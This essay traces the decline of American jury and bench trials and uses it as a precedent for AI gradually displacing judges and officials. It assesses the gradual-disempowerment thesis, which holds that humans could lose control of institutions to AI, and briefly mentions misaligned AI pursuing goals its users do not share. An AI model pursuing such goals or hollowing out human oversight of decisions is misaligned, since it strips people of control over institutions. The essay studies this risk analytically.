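# The Vanishing Trial as a Precedent for the Gradual Replacement of Human Judgment by AI

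## The decline of the jury trial and the arrival of AI in case handling

The Sixth Amendment to the United States Constitution gives people accused of serious crimes the right to a jury trial, and the Seventh gives the parties to many federal civil suits a similar right. Both rights remain in force, but few people now use them. In the year to September 2025, about one in 240 federal civil cases reached a trial of any kind, and fewer than one in fifty federal criminal defendants stood trial. The other cases ended in guilty pleas, settlements, dropped claims, or a judge's ruling without a trial.

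Lawyers call this decline the "vanishing trial", a phrase that spread with Marc Galanter's *The Vanishing Trial* (2004), a study of federal and state courts. The decline is a possible precedent for how AI could affect human decision-makers in courts, tribunals and government agencies. Judges and officials might keep all their legal powers but lose most of their work, without any legislature voting for the change. The strength of the precedent depends partly on what declined and what replaced it, and the court records are less clear-cut on both points than the phrase suggests.

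### How a criminal case and a civil case end

When federal prosecutors charge a man with having a gun despite an earlier felony conviction, a judge decides whether he waits in jail or at home. His lawyer may ask the judge to exclude evidence, for example because the police searched his car unlawfully. If the case against him falls apart, the court dismisses the charge without a verdict. U.S. Courts' *Table D-4*, an annual count of how federal criminal cases end, lists 5,795 defendants of roughly this kind for the year to September 2025, including 335 whose cases were dismissed.

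Far more of these defendants, 5,285 in all, pleaded guilty. Most pleas follow a plea bargain, in which the defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter charge or sentence. By pleading guilty he waives his right to trial, which means he makes a legally valid decision to give up that right in that particular case. A judge asks him in open court whether he understands this, and later sentences him without a jury trial to test the evidence against him.

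Only 175 of the 5,795 defendants went to trial. In a jury trial, lay citizens hear the witnesses and decide whether the prosecution has proved its case. In a bench trial, a judge does this alone. Juries tried 134 defendants and acquitted 25, and judges tried 41 and acquitted 10.

Suppose a woman sues her former employer in federal court, alleging that it fired her because of her race. The employer can immediately ask the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that her complaint describes nothing unlawful even if everything in it is true. If the judge refuses, the two sides enter discovery, in which each hands over documents and questions the other's witnesses under oath. The employer may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge gives when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter, so the law settles the result.

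The two sides can settle at any point. The employer typically pays the woman, she gives up her claim, and nobody rules on who was right. *The Visible Trial*, Tracey George and Albert Yoon's study of four decades of federal cases, found that civil cases lasted 15 months on average when they settled and about 28 when they went to trial. The woman may also abandon the suit, and an employer that never responds loses by default. If none of this happens, a jury or a judge tries the case.

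The word "dismissal" in this account causes confusion later because it can mean that a judge threw out the woman's claim, that she withdrew it to sue elsewhere, or that the two sides settled and told the court to close the file.

### How far trials have fallen

Galanter found that the share of federal civil cases that ended by trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. The number of trials fell by 60% from the mid-1980s. His 2005 Senate testimony, *The Vanishing Trial*, reports that courts tried about 15% of criminal defendants in 1962 and under 5% in 2002.

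Federal courts closed about five times as many civil cases in 2002 as in 1962. The number of trials also grew until the mid-1980s, but more slowly than the caseload, so the share of cases that went to trial fell. After that, the number of trials fell too. Galanter attributed this decline mainly to rising cost and risk, procedures that encouraged people to avoid trial, and judges who increasingly saw their role as resolving disputes. Most suits did not go to trial in earlier periods either. George and Yoon put the federal civil trial rate at only 15% in 1940.

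Completed trials are rarer than these figures suggest. The courts' administrative office treats as a trial any contested proceeding, before a jury or a judge alone, at which someone introduces evidence, and it counts every case that ended during or after one. Galanter and Frozena (2014) point out in *A Grin without a Cat* that this count includes cases the parties settled partway through, which made up nearly a fifth of the total in the years up to 2002.

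The table below continues the series to 2025. The civil figures come from U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*. The criminal figures are the sum of convictions and acquittals at trial in U.S. Courts' *Table 5.4* and, for 2025, in the newer count used for the gun cases above.

| Year | Civil jury trials | Civil bench trials | Civil cases reaching trial | Criminal defendants tried | Share of criminal defendants |
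|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4,783 | 4,480 | 4.3% | 7,874 | 13.9% |
| 1995 | 4,126 | 3,317 | 3.2% | 4,765 | 8.7% |
| 2005 | 2,610 | 1,289 | 1.4% | 3,835 | 4.5% |
| 2010 | 2,251 | 1,058 | 1.1% | 2,746 | 2.8% |
| 2015 | 2,091 | 877 | 1.1% | 2,084 | 2.6% |
| 2020 | 827 | 538 | 0.5% | 1,425 | 2.0% |
| 2025 | 1,182 | 499 | 0.4% | 1,555 | 1.9% |

One district skews the table's 0.4% civil trial rate for 2025. U.S. Courts' *Table C-4* gives 1,681 trials among 407,379 closed cases, but U.S. Courts' *Table C-4A* shows that the Northern District of Florida alone closed 149,259 of those cases, with 11 trials. That district hosts a mass litigation over allegedly defective earplugs, in which new filings fell from 23,624 the year before to 15 in 2025, as CPR's *MDL Cases Soar* reports. Without that district, the national rate is about 0.65%, a little above the rate for 2020, when the pandemic closed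 courtrooms for months. The decline may therefore have paused in the last few years, though at a very low level, with 43% fewer civil trials in 2025 than in 2015.

The criminal trial rate also depends on the mix of cases. Immigration offenses accounted for 33,929 of the 82,042 federal defendants in 2025, and only 81 of them stood trial. The rate was about 3.1% among all other defendants and close to 9% for violent offenses.

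State courts handle most American litigation and publish patchier data, but the trend is the same. Galanter and Frozena report that civil trials in a sample of the country's most populous counties fell from 22,451 in 1992 to 10,813 in 2005, and no category of case had more trials in 2005 than in 1992. *The Diminished Trial* (2018) cites 2016 figures from 24 jurisdictions, where juries resolved between 0.05% and 0.5% of civil cases. In Oregon in 2025, jury trials accounted for 0.2% of civil cases and 3.69% of felony cases, according to the Oregon Judicial Department's *State Trial Courts Cases Tried Analysis*.

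### Judges stopped holding trials too

Bench trials have declined faster than jury trials, which doesn't fit very well with the idea of an amateur institution losing ground to professionals. Galanter and Frozena (2010), in an earlier paper also titled *A grin without a cat*, found that federal courts held 41% as many civil jury trials in 2009 as in 1984, and only 15% as many civil bench trials. The table shows the same pattern between 1990 and 2025, with civil jury trials falling by 75% and civil bench trials by 89%. Criminal bench trials also fell somewhat faster than criminal jury trials (by 86% against 79%).

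Litigants moved away from both jury and bench trials. By Galanter and Frozena's count, federal judges went from holding about forty trials a year each to about ten. If litigants had mainly wanted to avoid juries, many could have agreed to let a judge try the case, and bench trials should have held steady or even grown.

A second official series, U.S. Courts' *Table 6.4*, counts "trials completed" and includes hearings on emergency orders and contested motions if someone introduces evidence. On this wider count, judges and juries completed 3,377 civil trials in 2025, twice the figure above. The order of decline also reverses, with civil jury trials falling to 22% of their 1990 level and civil proceedings before a judge alone falling to 35%. Criminal proceedings without a jury rose from 3,870 to 5,266. The most likely explanation is that judges still hear a good deal of evidence on side questions,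 such as whether to admit a confession or freeze a bank account, but have nearly stopped hearing whole cases and then deciding them.

Some trials also moved out of the courts. Galanter and Frozena report that trial-like hearings have grown more common in administrative agencies, in private arbitration and inside large organizations. The decision-maker in these hearings is usually a specialist, the procedure is often more perfunctory, and no jurors or spectators attend. Galanter and Frozena suggest that "displacement" may describe the change better than "disappearance", and they noted that no one had studied how well these forums establish facts. The growth of these forums matters for the comparison with AI because a count of courtroom trials leaves out decisions by agency officials and arbitrators.

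### Private settlements or judges' rulings

Gillian Hadfield, then a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubted the common assumption that trials are vanishing because parties now settle instead. If settlements had replaced trials, public officials were deciding fewer disputes than before. But judges might have been deciding as many disputes as ever, only earlier and on paper, through dismissals and summary judgments. The usual statistics could not distinguish between these possibilities because researchers tended to count any case without a trial as a settlement.

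Court clerks enter a code for how each federal case ends. To find out what the codes meant in practice, Hadfield (2004), in *Where have all the trials gone?*, read the electronic dockets of random samples of cases that ended in 2000 and 2001. The samples included 400 cases for each of four ambiguous codes and 200 for the code "dismissed: settled". They left out prisoners' petitions and government suits to recover student loans and overpayments, which tend to end in unusual ways.

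The settlement code proved fairly reliable, with 85% of its cases clearly settled. The codes for judges' rulings did not. Of the cases under "judgment on motion before trial", only 31% had ended in a final ruling by a judge. Another 28% had settled. A further 28% had not really ended at all: a judge had transferred them, paused them, merged them with others, or dismissed them in a way that left the plaintiff free to sue again. Under "dismissed: other" the share of true rulings was 35%, and more than half of the "voluntary" dismissals turned out to be settlements. (Hadfield is careful to say that the clerks had not necessarily made mistakes. The error, as high as 69% for one code, is the one that a researcher makes by taking the label at face value.)

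Hadfield then used these results to correct the figures for 2000 and compared them with 1970, looking only at contested cases that had reached a final outcome. Settlements, including judgments that both sides agreed to, barely changed, from 73% to 72%. Rulings by judges without trial rose from 17% to 23%, while trials fell from 10% to a little under 5%. If the 1970 codes were as unreliable as those of 2000, the shift is larger, with settlements falling from 78% to 72% and rulings without trial rising from 9% to 23%. Under either assumption, rulings without trial replaced the lost trials, and the share of cases that settled did not rise.

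This result is surprising but fragile. The 1970 dockets exist only on paper and Hadfield did not audit them, so the result depends on assumptions about what clerks meant by a code at the time. She calls one of these assumptions "admittedly heroic". Her data also end before much of the fall in trial numbers. Federal courts held 5,779 civil trials in 2000 and 1,681 in 2025.

George and Yoon do cover the later years, and they make a similar but larger claim, that judges adjudicated over 60% of all civil filings between 1980 and 2019 without a trial. That figure is almost certainly too high, because it relies on the same codes that Hadfield found unreliable and counts voluntary dismissals, abandoned suits and defaults as adjudication. Hadfield's corrected share for 2000, out of all closed cases in her narrower set, was 13%. George and Yoon also note that settlements take longer on average than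 dismissals or pretrial judgments, and infer that many parties settle after a judge's early rulings have shown them how strong their cases are. This is plausible for a case like that of the dismissed employee, whose bargaining position changes a lot once a judge has refused summary judgment. But average durations are weak evidence for it, since the cases that settle late may be the more complicated ones.

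Settlement and summary judgment probably both grew at the expense of trials in some kinds of case, but nobody has measured well how much each contributed. The difference between them matters for AI because a settlement takes the decision away from public officials altogether, whereas a summary judgment leaves it to a human judge but removes live witnesses.

### Where AI enters a case

AI can enter a case through the parties or through the official who decides it. For the parties, the main product is a forecast of the chance of winning and the likely sentence or award. The arithmetic is old and does not require AI. A public calculator on a law firm's website, Dallas Justice's *Plea Deal vs. Trial in Federal Court*, gives an example in which defendants convicted at trial receive about 1.8 times the sentence of those who plead guilty, while 8.7% of those tried go free. Combining these figures,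 it puts the expected result of a trial at about 1.61 times the plea sentence. The firm describes the underlying tables as baselines for past defendants, not predictions. An AI forecaster would use the police report, the witness statements and the judge's earlier rulings to tailor the estimate to the individual case. Such a forecast changes nobody's legal powers, but it influences the choice between a bargain and a trial, before any judge or jury has the case to decide.

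Two other kinds of tool, risk scores and drafting tools, help the official. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or commit another offense, based on what happened to people with similar records. A judge might see one when deciding whether the man with the gun goes home before trial, and again at sentencing. Some scores come from a simple points table and others from machine learning. In a drafting tool, a language model summarizes the filings, looks for precedents and writes a proposed order, which the judge can edit, reject or sign. Summary judgment suits such tools unusually well because the judge decides it on written arguments and documents. If Hadfield is right about what replaced trials, the courts had moved part of their work into the form that language models handle most easily long before those models existed.

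The last kind is the automated decision, in which software grants or refuses what a person has asked for, and the result stands unless somebody challenges it. Algorithmic adjudication is the term for software wholly or largely deciding a claim, a charge or an entitlement in this way. It works best where cases are numerous and the facts arrive in standard form, as with many welfare claims, tax assessments and traffic fines, so agencies are more likely to use it than trial courts. Many designs keep a human in the loop, a person who must approve the output before it takes effect or who may override it. The software is then formally a drafting tool again, but whether it works as one in practice depends on how often that person reads the case and reaches a different answer.

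## The argument from the jury's decline to AI, premise by premise

Judges, benefits officers and other officials could lose most of their deciding to AI while the law still entitles people to a human decision. The jury's decline supports that prediction only if several separate claims hold:

1. The jury's role shrank while the right to a jury stood.
2. Pressure to process cases cheaply drove the change.
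3. The pressure worked through choices that were rational for each person who made them.
4. AI brings the same pressure, and the same kind of choice, to other human decision-makers.
5. A right that few people use does not preserve the influence of the decision-maker it names.
6. No difference between the jury's case and AI breaks the parallel.

This six-step version is a reconstruction that joins claims by writers who mostly had other purposes. Galanter's work supplies premise 1 and much of premise 2. Premises 3 and 5 draw on writing about gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose influence over institutions without a sudden takeover, as AI gradually replaces their participation. Premise 4 comes mainly from lawyers and judges who worry about overloaded courts. Writers rarely state premise 6, but any argument from a precedent needs it.

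### What each premise requires

Premise 1 has the best support. The federal figures show a wide gap between the law as written and actual practice, and the legal historian John Langbein has described such a gap in criminal cases too. Bench trials have declined even faster than jury trials, which probably helps the comparison with AI, because judges also lost this work and, as salaried professionals, they are more like the officials AI might displace than jurors are.

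Premise 2 doesn't distinguish the parties' costs, which include legal fees and the risk of a bad loss, from the courts' limited supply of judges and courtrooms. A shortage of judges and courtrooms can't easily explain the whole decline. If federal courts had simply run out of room, they could have kept holding about as many trials as before, and only the share of cases tried would have fallen. The number of civil trials fell too, so either trials became longer or the parties and judges wanted fewer of them. Courts can also raise the parties' costs, since they often respond to a surge of cases by tightening procedure and narrowing rights, as Arbel (2025) argues in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*.

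In premise 3, a choice is rational if it leaves the chooser better off, as far as she can tell, given the rules and offers in front of her. The offers need not be fair. A defendant who pleads guilty because a conviction at trial would nearly double his sentence chooses rationally, even though a prosecutor and a legislature set those terms.

Civil cases fit this premise less well. If Hadfield is right that judges' rulings replaced the lost civil trials, many plaintiffs never chose to forgo a trial. An employee who loses on summary judgment may have wanted a jury. Her employer and the judge did make choices that led to that outcome, but if those choices count, the premise describes officials saving resources by limiting a right more than people giving one up.

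Premise 4 is that AI increases the pressure on officials and also offers them an easy way to relieve it. There is some evidence for the increase. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that, excluding prisoners' suits, people without lawyers accounted for 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025, compared with a long-run average of 11%. The growth was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents.

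State courts were moving work away from judges well before language models existed. *Managerial Courts* (Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer 2026) describes how Miami-Dade County handled the foreclosure crisis, when filings rose from about 9,500 to more than 121,000. The court hired case managers to screen each file and flag the legal issues for the judge on a cover sheet, and it set up a mediation program that resolved cases without a judge. Engstrom and colleagues expect AI to accelerate such methods. In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026), a California judge, wants courts to consider using AI to help decide cases, and one reason is caseloads of around 1,000 per judge. *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (Ehrlich 2026) calls the pull of AI-drafted rulings "likely irresistible".

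All this is stronger evidence of pressure to replace human judgment than of actual replacement. No country has yet replaced human judges with AI, according to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026). AI could also make human decisions cheaper by cutting the cost of preparing for a trial, and more people might then be able to afford one. Arbel wants courts to adopt AI so that they can hear more claims without shrinking rights. According to a less hopeful report on the legal industry from AI as Normal Technology, judges facing a flood of AI-assisted filings can be expected to take longer over disputes or to delegate more to assistants. Premise 4 requires that they delegate to software.

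Premise 5 covers two routes to the same loss. In a bypass, cases stop reaching a decision-maker whose powers are unchanged, as happened to juries. In hollowing out, cases still reach a human decision-maker, but their own judgment no longer affects most results. Either route can leave a nominal right, which the law still grants but few people can afford or dare to use. Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges but It Can't Replace Them Yet* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's 2023 prediction that human judges "will be around for a while". Roberts is probably right, but juries are also still around, even though few cases reach them.

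The main doubt about premise 5 is that rare trials may still shape the bargains that replace them. Defendants and prosecutors both consider what a jury would do when they bargain, an influence lawyers call the shadow of the trial. If that influence is strong, the trials of 1,555 federal defendants in 2025 affected the cases of the other 80,000, and juries lost much less power than the trial counts suggest.

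Premise 6 denies that there is any important difference between the jury's decline and displacement by AI, so nobody can prove it outright, only test it against likely candidates. One is that jurors lost their work to other people, while a judge would lose it to software. Another is that a defendant can waive a jury for himself, but it is less clear that he could waive a human judge. Some differences would make displacement by AI faster than the jury's decline. For example, prosecutors have limited time to negotiate pleas, while software can process almost any number of cases.

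### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this kind of displacement could spread through a whole society. According to the paper, people keep institutions roughly in line with human interests in two ways. Explicit influence works through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit influence arises because institutions need people to function. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices, for example, can't ignore them entirely. Even if no AI system seeks power, institutions need people less as AI becomes more competitive than they are in almost every role. Implicit influence then fades, which weakens explicit influence too.

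In law, they expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI to advise them on which bills to pass, to draft those bills, and even to explain existing law. People would remain nominally sovereign while AI systems did much of the work of carrying out the law. Democratic processes might persist formally but mean less, which is premise 5 applied to a whole state.

The jury's decline shows how implicit influence can disappear. A prosecutor who has to persuade twelve citizens needs a case that ordinary people find convincing. When a defendant pleads guilty, the prosecutor no longer has to persuade a jury in that case, even though the jury's formal powers haven't changed.

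But the decisions jurors lost passed to other people, namely prosecutors, judges, arbitrators and agency officials. This fits a criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay about the thesis. The essay predicts that unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their users don't share, power will concentrate in a small group of people and humanity as a whole will not lose it. It adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be an improvement, because human decision-makers are so flawed. The jury's history can't settle that point, since it shows only that the jury's role shrank, not whether the results got worse.

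The same essay suggests that people can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, but the jury's history is discouraging. Galanter documented the decline in trials in 2004 and lawyers discussed it widely, yet federal civil trials fell by another 57% between 2005 and 2025. Time to respond helps only if enough people with the power to act consider the change a problem, and many judges and litigants may have been content with fewer trials.

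The precedent is weakest on permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar path, in which decisions to delegate, each reasonable on its own, combine to weaken the institutions people use to challenge and revise decisions. It represents effective human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but a low value amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. The jury's decline doesn't meet that condition, because a defendant facing a serious federal charge can still insist on a jury, and Congress could change the sentencing laws that make doing so dangerous.

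### The missing mechanisms

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios are too smooth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines the account of Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In his reading, the feedback loops in both accounts only reinforce the decline. He objects that people notice what is happening to them and organize against it. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s.

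Jedlička lists several mechanisms that the scenarios neglect:

- People act on their interpretation of AI, whether or not it is accurate.
- Groups mobilize for and against the technology.
- Early choices become hard to reverse.
- Countries with different institutions adopt AI at different speeds.
- Some people become attached to AI systems, while others react against a perceived loss of freedom.

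Any of these could make AI's course branch, stall or reverse. He uses historical analogies to think about such patterns, and doesn't expect AI to repeat any one of them.

The jury's history partly fills this gap by suggesting why resistance might never form. The textile workers stood to lose their wages, but no juror loses a livelihood when a defendant pleads guilty, and the defendant usually gets a shorter sentence in return. Much of the harm falls on people outside the deal, such as members of the public who never hear the evidence, and they have little reason to organize over any particular plea.

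The jury's decline also shows how choices can become hard to reverse. If one in ten federal defendants had insisted on a trial in 2025, the courts would have had to hold about five times as many criminal trials as they did. Officials who rely on guilty pleas to handle their caseload have a strong reason to keep defendants pleading guilty.

Judges are better organized than jurors, and some already object to AI. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* cites the Ljubljana Statement of May 2025, in which an association of European judges declared that AI should never replace human judges. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge, objects to a pilot program that helps judges there draft rulings. Jurors put up no real equivalent of this opposition, so it counts against premise 6. But even if it protects judges' jobs, it may not protect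 their work, since federal judges kept their posts and powers while bench trials nearly vanished.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a mechanism specifically for AI. Institutions that focus on whatever is most salient begin to see human deliberation as slow and expensive. They delegate more to AI, people lose the skills they no longer practice, and eventually nobody can contest the AI's decisions. The jury's history matches the early steps fairly well. Deliberation came to be seen as an expense to avoid, and federal judges, who now hold far fewer trials, have probably lost some practice. The jury's history has no parallel to the last step, in which nobody can contest the decisions.

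*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, another online essay, objects instead that such models wrongly assume institutions are healthy at the start. American courts, for example, had largely stopped holding trials before AI arrived, so a later fall in human decision-making might continue an old trend and owe little to AI.

### Earlier comparisons between courts and AI

The closest precedent for the argument is an article by Joseph Blass, a legal scholar trained in computer science. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* (Blass, 2022) asks what it would mean for software to do the same job as a judge. Computer scientists call two systems behaviorally equivalent if a given observer can't tell them apart. Suppose one program adds 47 and 85 digit by digit, while another moves one unit at a time from the second number to the first until the second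 is zero. The programs are equivalent to someone who sees only the answer, 132, but not to a programmer who sees how long each one takes.

An appeal judge sees a ruling and the reasons for it, but can't tell from these whether the trial judge studied a clerk's draft or signed it unread. The same would be true of a draft by AI. Blass imagines a computer that rules on evidence exactly as a particular judge would. Even then, the judge would be applying the computer's judgment and not her own, which would make her "a passenger in her own courtroom". This is the purest form of hollowing out, because the rulings would be the same as if she had made them herself.

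Blass also warns that changing one part of a legal system alters how people behave in the others. His main example is the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, through which Congress tried to make sentences more uniform by limiting judges' discretion. According to Blass, the Act led most defendants to take plea deals, which lawmakers didn't expect because they hadn't considered how the prospect of a guaranteed sentence would affect bargaining. A more predictable automated judge could similarly change which cases people bring and how they argue them.

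Blass's causal claim is too strong. Trials were already the exception in federal criminal cases in 1962, long before the Act. The share of defendants tried did fall by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2005, which is consistent with the Act speeding up the decline, though other changes in those years could have contributed. Blass also argues for much less than the six premises. He uses the Act as a warning about side effects and doesn't predict that AI will displace judges as plea bargaining displaced juries.

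Other writers use the history differently. *Don't Kill the Baby* (2024) cites Galanter's figures to argue for using AI, with arbitration as a testing ground before the courts. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, chose other precedents in an interview with Robert Wiblin: kings who became figureheads, and English aristocrats who owned the land but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. The king is a better model than the jury for a judge who signs whatever the software drafts, because he keeps his office and still performs its formal duties. The Cobb County Courier's *AI is showing up in court cases* treats the jury as an alternative to AI rather than as a warning of what AI might do, describing it as a group of people who accept moral responsibility for a verdict.

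### How much the precedent could prove

The jury's decline could serve simply as a concrete illustration of how a right can survive in law while falling out of use in practice. This requires little more than premise 1. But the illustration would fail if it drew attention to the wrong danger. If the main effect of AI is that officials still sign every decision but exercise little judgment of their own, the example of the jury will lead people to look for a fall in the number of cases reaching officials, when every case still reaches them.

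The jury's decline can also be used more ambitiously, as proof that such displacement can happen. One real example is enough to refute the claim that a legal right to a human decision-maker guarantees that person a continuing role. This use needs premises 1, 2, 3 and 5, but not premise 4, because it makes no forecast about AI. It would be defeated by evidence that juries still control most outcomes because parties bargain according to what they expect a jury to decide. Evidence that lawmakers and judges had cut the right back themselves, for instance by imposing heavy sentences on defendants who exercised it, would also defeat it, because the example would then show officials restricting a right rather than a role fading by itself.

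The most demanding use of the jury's decline is as a causal model that would predict where and how quickly AI will displace human judgment. This use needs all six premises, and the history of one country can't establish them because several possible causes changed together. The model does make testable predictions. Displacement should come fastest where caseloads are heavy, where people can waive a human decision, and where waiving it brings an immediate reward.

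If judges in courts with heavy caseloads and cheap, accurate AI kept reaching their own conclusions, that would be strong evidence against the model. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, explains how this could happen. A tool may predict well but no better than judges do, and even a tool that outperforms judges may not improve their decisions when they use it as advice. If judges habitually ignore the advice, the tool's accuracy will change little in practice.

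## Rights that can be waived and requirements that cannot

The trial counts establish the first half of Premise 1, that the jury's role shrank. The second half, that the right to a jury remained in place, is harder to assess because courts can change who holds a right and who may waive it without any change to the constitution's text.

### What makes a right nominal

A nominal right is one that few people can afford or dare to use. It differs from a right that a legislature has repealed, which nobody can claim, and from one that courts have narrowed, which people can still claim but which gives them less. In 1970, for instance, the Supreme Court dropped its rule that a criminal jury must have twelve members. Florida now uses six jurors in every criminal case without a possible death sentence, and five other states use six in some trials. The Court agreed in June 2026 to reconsider its 1970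 ruling, according to *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors* (Sherman, 2026).

A right can also go unused because people are content without it. Few defendants represent themselves in court, though they are entitled to, because most would rather have a lawyer. Whether an unused right is unwanted or exists only in name depends on how many people would use it if doing so brought no added burden.

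Nobody knows how many criminal defendants give up a jury trial willingly, but those who insist on one can risk a much longer sentence. Reason's *A Supreme Court Decision Restricting Appeal Waivers Underlines the Injustice of Coercive* (2026) describes how Kentucky charged Paul Hayes with forging a check for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty and threatened a charge carrying a life sentence if he did not. Hayes went to trial and was sentenced to life, and in 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the prosecutor's tactics. The right to a jury is nominal for a defendant in that position. Other defendants face overwhelming evidence and might plead guilty for a small sentence reduction or none, and the count of guilty pleas doesn't separate the two groups.

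### A constitutional command that lapsed without an amendment

Langbein makes the best-known case for premise 1 in *On the Myth of Written Constitutions* (1992). Article III of the Constitution requires jury trials for "all Crimes" except impeachments, and the Sixth Amendment repeats the word "all". Langbein argues that the drafters meant it literally, because serious cases did go to juries at the time. When an eighteenth-century English defendant tried to plead guilty, the judge would often urge him to plead not guilty and go before a jury. Two hundred years later both texts were still in force, but Langbein thought "virtually none" would describe the practice better than "all". In state courts in 1988, 91% of felony convictions came from plea bargains and another 4% from bench trials.

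Langbein attributes the decline of jury trials to changes in the trial itself. The Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, could once hold a dozen or more felony jury trials in one courtroom in a day. Lawyers seldom took part, there was almost no law of evidence, and nobody could effectively appeal. Langbein doesn't want to return to such trials. English and American courts made trials fairer by letting opposing lawyers run them and adding more and more rules, but this eventually made jury trials too slow and costly for everyday use. Prosecutors, judges and defense lawyers then found it more convenient to make deals. In his view, a constitutional text can't enforce itself, and the guarantee of jury trial failed because the professionals who ran the system stopped supporting it.

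Reformers in continental Europe admired the English jury but thought it too cumbersome for large numbers of cases, so they put lay people alongside professional judges in a simpler procedure. Langbein concludes that Europeans preserved more of the jury tradition than Americans did, because lay people in Europe still take part in every serious case.

Langbein partly concedes a weak point in his argument, which is that the Constitution never made jury trial compulsory for a defendant who admitted the crime. The eighteenth-century defendant could plead guilty too, and "What he lacked was the inducement." A defender of plea bargaining can therefore reply that the constitutional command of jury trial still holds, because any defendant who insists on a jury for a serious charge gets one. Langbein answers that a choice made under threat of a much heavier sentence is coerced.

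The eighteenth-century evidence gives him some support, since almost nobody pleaded guilty when there was no reward for it. But it doesn't show how many defendants would want a trial today. Trials then were short, and judges discouraged guilty pleas. Convicted felons could also be hanged within days, so defendants had little to lose by going to trial.

### From a limit on courts to a right of defendants

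Langbein describes a right that stayed the same in law while practice changed around it. *The First Criminal Procedure Revolution* (2025), by the New York University law professor Emma Kaufman, argues that the law changed too. American courts once treated many of the rules now called defendants' rights as conditions of their jurisdiction, meaning their legal authority to hear a case. NYU Law's *Emma Kaufman explores how rules became rights and transformed US criminal justice* gives the example of a jury with only eleven members. The court then lacked jurisdiction, so the conviction was void even if the defendant had agreed to the smaller jury, because the rule protected the public as well as him.

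Between 1875 and 1930, courts turned one requirement after another into a personal right that a defendant could waive. Kaufman lists the rights to a jury, to an indictment, to be present at one's own trial and to be tried where the crime took place. She argues that this made mass processing possible because defendants could trade away rights that belonged to them personally.

The 1858 New York murder case *Cancemi v. People* shows how the older rule worked. With Cancemi's express consent, the trial court let one juror leave and took a verdict from the other eleven. The appeal court threw out the conviction. It reasoned that the public has an interest in the life and liberty of every citizen, so neither the prosecutor nor the defendant could agree to change the tribunal. The judges also worried that if a defendant could do without one juror, there would be no good reason why he couldn't do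 without all twelve.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that logic in *Patton v. United States* (1930) and drew the opposite conclusion. A week into the defendants' trial for conspiring to bribe a federal prohibition agent, a juror fell ill, and everyone agreed to continue with eleven. The jury convicted the defendants, who argued on appeal that they had no power to agree to this. The Court asked whether the Constitution set up the jury "as a part of the frame of government" or only guaranteed it to the accused. It chose the second reading and held that a defendant who could waive one juror could waive the whole jury and let a judge decide.

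In dropping the old rule, the justices reasoned that it dated from a time when defendants could not testify and felony defendants had no right to a lawyer, so courts had to protect them from their own mistakes. By 1930 defendants had lawyers and could testify. The Court kept some public control by requiring the prosecutor to consent to a waiver and the judge to approve it. The judge is supposed to consider each waiver with care and not as "a mere matter of rote".

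*Patton* also complicates Kaufman's account of cause and effect. Even the *Cancemi* court accepted that a defendant could plead guilty to any charge, as long as he understood what he was doing. Most federal defendants today plead guilty, and defendants could do so before courts let them waive only the jury. Plea bargaining was also well established before 1930. Ortman (2020), in *When Plea Bargaining Became Normal*, writes that scholars and reformers discovered in the 1920s that it dominated American criminal courts, and denounced it as abusive. The justices in *Patton* even relied on guilty pleas to justify their decision. They saw no sense in letting a defendant avoid any trial by admitting the crime but forbidding him to avoid only the jury.

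Plea bargaining probably shaped the doctrine of waiver at least as much as the doctrine shaped plea bargaining. *Patton* directly allowed federal bench trials for serious crimes, but judges alone tried only 1 in 4 of the gun defendants who went to trial in 2025. Kaufman's broader point is stronger, that once courts treated the jury as a right belonging only to the defendant, they had little reason to object when he traded it away in a plea bargain.

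The jury can serve as proof that a role fades by itself only if judges did not cut back the right to a jury trial. Judges moved control of that right from the public to the defendant, and they later allowed prosecutors to seek much harsher punishment for defendants who used it. But they did not take the jury away from a federal defendant who insists on one. Premise 1 is therefore true of the right to demand a jury, but false of the older requirement that a contested criminal charge go before one.

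### Courts adapt to a system of pleas

By 2012 the Supreme Court was describing the change as settled fact. Anthony Cooper had shot a woman, and Michigan prosecutors offered to recommend a minimum sentence of 51 to 85 months if he pleaded guilty. Cooper refused because his lawyer wrongly told him that a jury couldn't convict him when all the wounds were below the waist. He went to trial and was sentenced to 185 to 360 months. In *Lafler v. Cooper* the Court held, by five votes to four, that this advice had violated his right to a lawyer's effective help. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that criminal justice was "for the most part a system of pleas, not a system of trials", in a passage reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*. He noted that guilty pleas produced 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones.

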